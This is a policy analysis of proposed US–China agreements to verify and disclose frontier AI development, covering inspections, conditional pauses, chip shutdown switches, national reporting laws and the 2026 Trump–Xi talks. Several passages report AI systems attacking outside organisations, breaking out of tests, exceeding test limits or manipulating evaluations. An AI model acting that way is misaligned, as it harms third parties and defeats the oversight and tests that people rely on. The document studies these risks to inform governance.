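Under the full agreement, a member accused of a breach by another member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The executive council, initially the United States and China, could then approve a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Those actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

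Under the draft's procedure, either of the two great powers could block an inquiry into its own conduct, because the council acts only by consensus. Yet any member with credible evidence could launch a protective action without the council's approval. This is a flaw, because it makes a suspected great power harder to investigate than to attack. Each power would have its own intelligence and full access to the technical body's findings, which would help, but letting the technical body order inspections itself would be better.

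Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could leak secrets, and would create powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. They acknowledge that because it leaves existing chips intact, a state that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. They also accept that neither government is yet worried enough to sign. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft, adds in *The Closing Window* that leaders may be unwilling to threaten force, which would weaken deterrence. But he expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would also be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others.

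### Wagman's agreed brakes

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a less drastic agreement. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of work to slow or pause when those signs appeared, without setting a permanent limit on AI development.

The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in computing power. Wagman thinks the two governments could agree on these despite their disagreements about censorship, surveillance and military AI, because neither gains from losing control of its AI systems. Verification could be imperfect as long as detection was likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, to deter cheating.

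The penalty for concealment must be higher when detection is less likely. Suppose a developer loses 10 by pausing. If it hides a warning sign, it has a probability *d* of being caught, and it must then pause and also pay a penalty *P*. Its average loss from hiding the sign is *d*(10 + *P*), so honesty is the better choice when *P* is at least 10(1 − *d*)/*d*. If inspectors catch half of all concealment, a penalty of 10 is enough. If they catch a tenth, it must be 90. Most of the proposed signs would appear first inside a company, so Wagman's plan needs either close inspection or severe penalties.

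Governments would probably accept these brakes more readily than an immediate ban, because they would give up nothing until a warning sign appeared. But Scher and colleagues object to waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a developer has trained such a model, it may be impossible to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Wagman partly answers this by placing the signs well before the danger, but the two governments would still have to agree on how early to place them.

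### If a great power leaves

The draft lets any member withdraw with twelve months' notice. A departing member must first hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and other members may still attack it if it later pursues superintelligence. These terms go well beyond those in past treaties, but a great power determined to leave could ignore them and the notice period. If it could link 3 million H100s efficiently, it could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten days.

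Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could make new chips stop working unless several countries renewed the chips' licences. These licences would have to be short. A 30-day licence would interrupt a 100-day training run, but a state with a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, before the licence expired.

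The switches could make a crisis worse. If each side feared that the other was about to shut down its data centres, each would have a reason to press its own switch first. Expiring licences are somewhat safer because nobody has to make a sudden decision, but refusing to renew one would still be a hostile act. Either measure would also need chips that a government could not secretly modify. Until such chips exist, the main restraint on a great power is the prospect that its rival will leave the agreement too.

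### States outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. A lasting limit on AI would therefore have to cover other countries, but an exchange of warnings between the United States and China would be useful even if no other country took part.

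Penalties are harder to justify against a country that never joined, because it has broken no promise. Members would do better to start by offering chips, cloud services and help with safety in return for inspection, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology. The United States and China could put heavy pressure on most countries that still refused. That pressure would be less effective if the country had already stockpiled chips, or if the United States or China protected it.

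### When the evidence is unclear

Permanent retaliation, which sustains the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, is dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. If false alarms occurred in 3% of years and each one ended the agreement, an agreement between two states that always kept their promises would have only a 54% chance of lasting 20 years.

Temporary penalties are more lenient. A state that could not explain a gap in its records might have to accept daily readings for three months, and lose some technical assistance if the gap remained. It would regain its benefits once inspectors were satisfied. The penalties must outweigh what a state gains by cheating, or it might accept them to keep its secrets. They are also no use against a breach that gives a state a decisive advantage within those three months, so the parties would need faster measures, such as pausing a suspicious cluster while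 inspectors investigate.

### Using force

Scher and colleagues argue that their draft treaty should mention force because an explicit threat deters better and a treaty can limit how force is used. An attacker would have to publicly explain its target, say what would make it stop, and avoid seizing territory or overthrowing the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but China or the United States seems unlikely to keep that promise while a rival bombs its data centres. The draft cites precedents such as the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran, but neither country could respond with nuclear weapons.

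The threat of attack could also undermine disclosure. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips in declared facilities partly because this would make the chips easier to disable. A state's declaration would then also be a list of targets, as it would under mutual assured AI malfunction. A government that feared attack would have a reason to leave some sites off the list, and if those sites were discovered, they could be used as evidence to justify a strike.

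An agreement limited to disclosure could leave out force. States would keep whatever right of self-defence they have under the UN Charter, but the agreement would not authorise an attack over a late report or an undeclared rack of chips alone.

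## How far have governments gone towards it?

As of December 2026, no government has accepted a binding duty to tell a rival about its own frontier AI development. Existing binding rules apply to companies, which mostly report to regulators in their own country. The United States and China have promised each other a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Britain has proposed international guardrails that include disclosure and independent checks, but other countries have not agreed to them.

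### What companies must report

| Rules | In force | Who must comply | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue | State Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
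| New York | From January 2027 | Much the same companies | New office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China | Since August 2023 | Public AI services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

The EU has the strongest of these laws. Developers must keep technical documents, including a record of the compute they used, and hand them over if regulators ask. For models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they must also test for severe risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the Commission. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, and the Commission tells developers in its guidelines to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. Of all the rules in force, this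 comes closest to the advance declaration in Daley's agreement, but it covers only models that a developer intends to offer in Europe.

The Commission can also test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

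California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This covers some models that never go on sale, which is useful because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. Developers must also publish a plan for managing severe risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours to report most incidents.

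There is no equivalent federal law. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes a nominally "voluntary" federal review of models before release that is forceful in practice. In December 2025, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the state rules may not last.

China's rules mainly govern the content that AI services show the public. Before launch, the provider must assess the service's security and file details with the regulator, including where the training data came from and how the service answers a set of test questions. The first category of risk in the national standard is content that violates "core socialist values". The rules exempt models that a company or institute develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover a secret military project. Separate rules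 give network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure.

The larger the fine, the less often regulators need to catch concealment to deter it. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue, while the EU's maximum of $1.5 billion is about eleven days'. Suppose reporting a problem would cause a delay costing the company $100 million. If regulators caught it hiding the problem, it would face the same delay and also pay the fine. Under California's maximum, regulators would have to catch 99% of concealment to make honesty cheaper. Under the EU's, they would need to catch only about 6%. A company might also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which could deter it more than California's fine does.

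### How much of this reaches another state?

The EU already requires some international transparency from AI developers as a condition of selling in its market. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. American and Chinese companies that sell there must therefore disclose information to a foreign regulator, and the authorities of 27 member states can request the technical documents. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement to protect it.

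A company can avoid these duties by staying out of Europe. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems a rival would most like to know about.

The American state laws don't require anyone to inform another country. If an AI agent in California broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese company, its developer would report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which could pass the report to the federal government. The federal government would then decide whether to tell China. China publishes a list of the AI services it has registered, but the names and filing dates on it reveal little about what the models can do.

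### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. In May, in Beijing, they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The agreement was not about nuclear first strikes or arms races. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two governments define the phrase differently. It also says the trade board they created seemed likely to leave out the hardest subjects, including AI, advanced chips and export controls.

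Officials then prepared the first American–Chinese talks on AI under this Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July. Incidents over the summer made the need for these talks clearer. The German Marshall Fund lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attacked outside organisations or exceeded the limits of a test, and a similar case involving Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each government might therefore have wanted to hear about accidents in the other's country.

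Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The official American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the AI passages from that account and from the Chinese State Council's version. In both, the two countries commit to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

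The main difference between the texts is that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a general name for AI, so the American wording does not mean the two countries reached an agreement about systems far better than people at nearly everything.

These are political promises, and neither passage sets a deadline for opening the channel or a penalty for not using it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could help in an emergency involving military AI, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

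### What the channel would carry

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, in prepared remarks published in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the United States expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Supporters of transparency make a similar case, although neither government would learn from testing methods how far the other's AI had advanced.

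A week later it was still unclear what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because an official who receives a warning needs to know whether it is genuine and whom to notify. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 had similarly modest aims, but it had dedicated equipment and operators at both ends.

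Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that they would draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. Xi also called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

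The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The pledge would be very hard to check because it is a statement of intentions, the kind of disclosure that inspectors can do least to confirm. Satellite images can show a missile launcher, but not whether an officer weighed the computer's advice before approving a strike or simply pressed a button.

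### The United Nations and other international bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise existing research without recommending particular policies. It has no power to demand information from companies or governments, and its remit excludes military AI. It could still help governments agree on what the evidence shows, much as climate scientists do, but it will rely on what developers choose to publish.

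The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It chose Geneva for the 2026 Dialogue and New York for the 2027 one. Smaller countries can question the leading AI powers at these meetings, but no country has to answer.

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and to report to each other on what they have done. It does not cover national defence or require anyone to declare training runs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary scheme in which developers answer standard questions about how they manage risks. It publishes the answers, so foreign governments can read them.

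### Britain's Manchester Compact

The most ambitious current proposal from a government came from Britain on 30 November 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on four guardrails, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
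- Developers should tell governments and the public what risks they know of, and should report incidents promptly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails cover disclosure and checking, which are two parts of enforced transparency. But the announcement does not specify whether a developer would report to foreign governments or only to its own, who would choose the experts, or what would happen to a country that refused. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which may settle some of these questions. Burnham has offered the Institute's help to other countries, which could give governments without their own testers a way to use the Compact.

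Britain would have to persuade the G20, which works by consensus. When the group's innovation ministers met under American leadership, their statement of 2 September 2026 emphasised national sovereignty. This suggests that members would resist foreign inspectors with a right of entry, although a government can share information without giving up sovereignty. Britain's own regulators also lack legal powers to examine frontier models. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the Institute evaluate their models.

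### Where the governments stand

The United States wants to stay ahead in AI and avoid international rules that might stop it. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote before the September summit, in a post quoted by the German Marshall Fund. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN a year earlier that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

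This does not rule out an agreement like Daley's, which sets no limit on what a company may build. Earlier in November Trump told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two countries to keep competing over AI even as they work together to reduce its risks. Reading the American position as support for inspection would be optimistic.

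China speaks more warmly about international cooperation. It supports a central role for the UN and is building its own group of partners. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. But it has not offered to let foreigners inspect its data centres. Cooperation on development and training would bring China influence without its having to reveal much about its best models.

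China's commerce ministry also published draft export controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to using it through a website or an app, and they would exempt technology that is already public. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

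Beijing will learn more from these rules about what its companies send abroad, but Washington will learn nothing. The rules could also hinder inspection, because an engineer who explained a restricted training method to a foreign inspector might be exporting it. American law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export. Both countries would probably have to write exceptions into their export rules before inspectors could do more than count chips.

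The EU sees regulation as a way to make people willing to use AI. Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as one of the Act's purposes. The EU's large market gives it power over companies, but it has no comparable power over the American or Chinese armed forces.

Smaller powers have mixed aims. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so it would not have to "choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. A South Korean law in force since January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report on their safety measures. The maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose it for at least the first year. Such countries have good reason to want information about dangerous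 projects elsewhere, and those that make chips or chipmaking machines could help verify that information.

### How this compares with Daley's agreement

| Part of Daley's agreement | Closest existing measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large training runs | Developers' notices to the European Commission | A duty between states, and coverage of unreleased and military models |
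| Tamper-evident records | Technical documents under the AI Act | Protected logs, and duties for cloud and data-centre operators |
| Chip inventories | Company sales records and export licences | A declaration by each state |
| A joint secretariat | The US–China dialogue | Permanent staff, shared data and a power to ask questions |
| Managed access | The Commission's power to test models | Inspection of one state at another's request |
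| Agreed consequences | Fines on companies | Any agreed penalty for a state |

Declaration is the most developed of the three main elements. Governments already have legal definitions of a large model, forms for companies to fill in and officials who read them. The EU's threshold is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁷ FLOP in some treaty proposals, so a law that used the higher figure would cover far fewer models. The United States and China could each require the same kind of notice and exchange short versions. To give each other useful warning, they would have to include models that companies use only internally, which the EU's rule leaves out, and decide what to do about military ones.

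Some countries check AI development within their own borders, but they hardly check each other's at all. The European Commission can examine an American company's model because the company wants European customers, but it cannot enter a data centre in Texas to see what else the chips are doing. The American and Chinese governments have even less access to each other's frontier developers, and sharing advice on how to test a model would not give either a right to see the results.

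The two countries have completed part of the first stage of the six-stage path that Scher and colleagues sketched in 2025. They have made a general commitment to human control, but they have neither promised not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure nor begun declaring their chips. The second stage, which includes confidential yearly descriptions of each side's most important systems, goes well beyond anything they have announced.

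The incident channel is the easiest part to improve. Washington and Beijing could agree that it covers any case where an AI system attacks an outside organisation during a test, and that a government must send an alert within, say, 24 hours of learning about it. Without such an agreement, a government that kept quiet about an accident would not clearly have broken any promise to the other. The alert could give the time, the kind of target and whether the attack had stopped, without describing the model. American officials would first need companies to report incidents to them sooner than the 15 days California allows.
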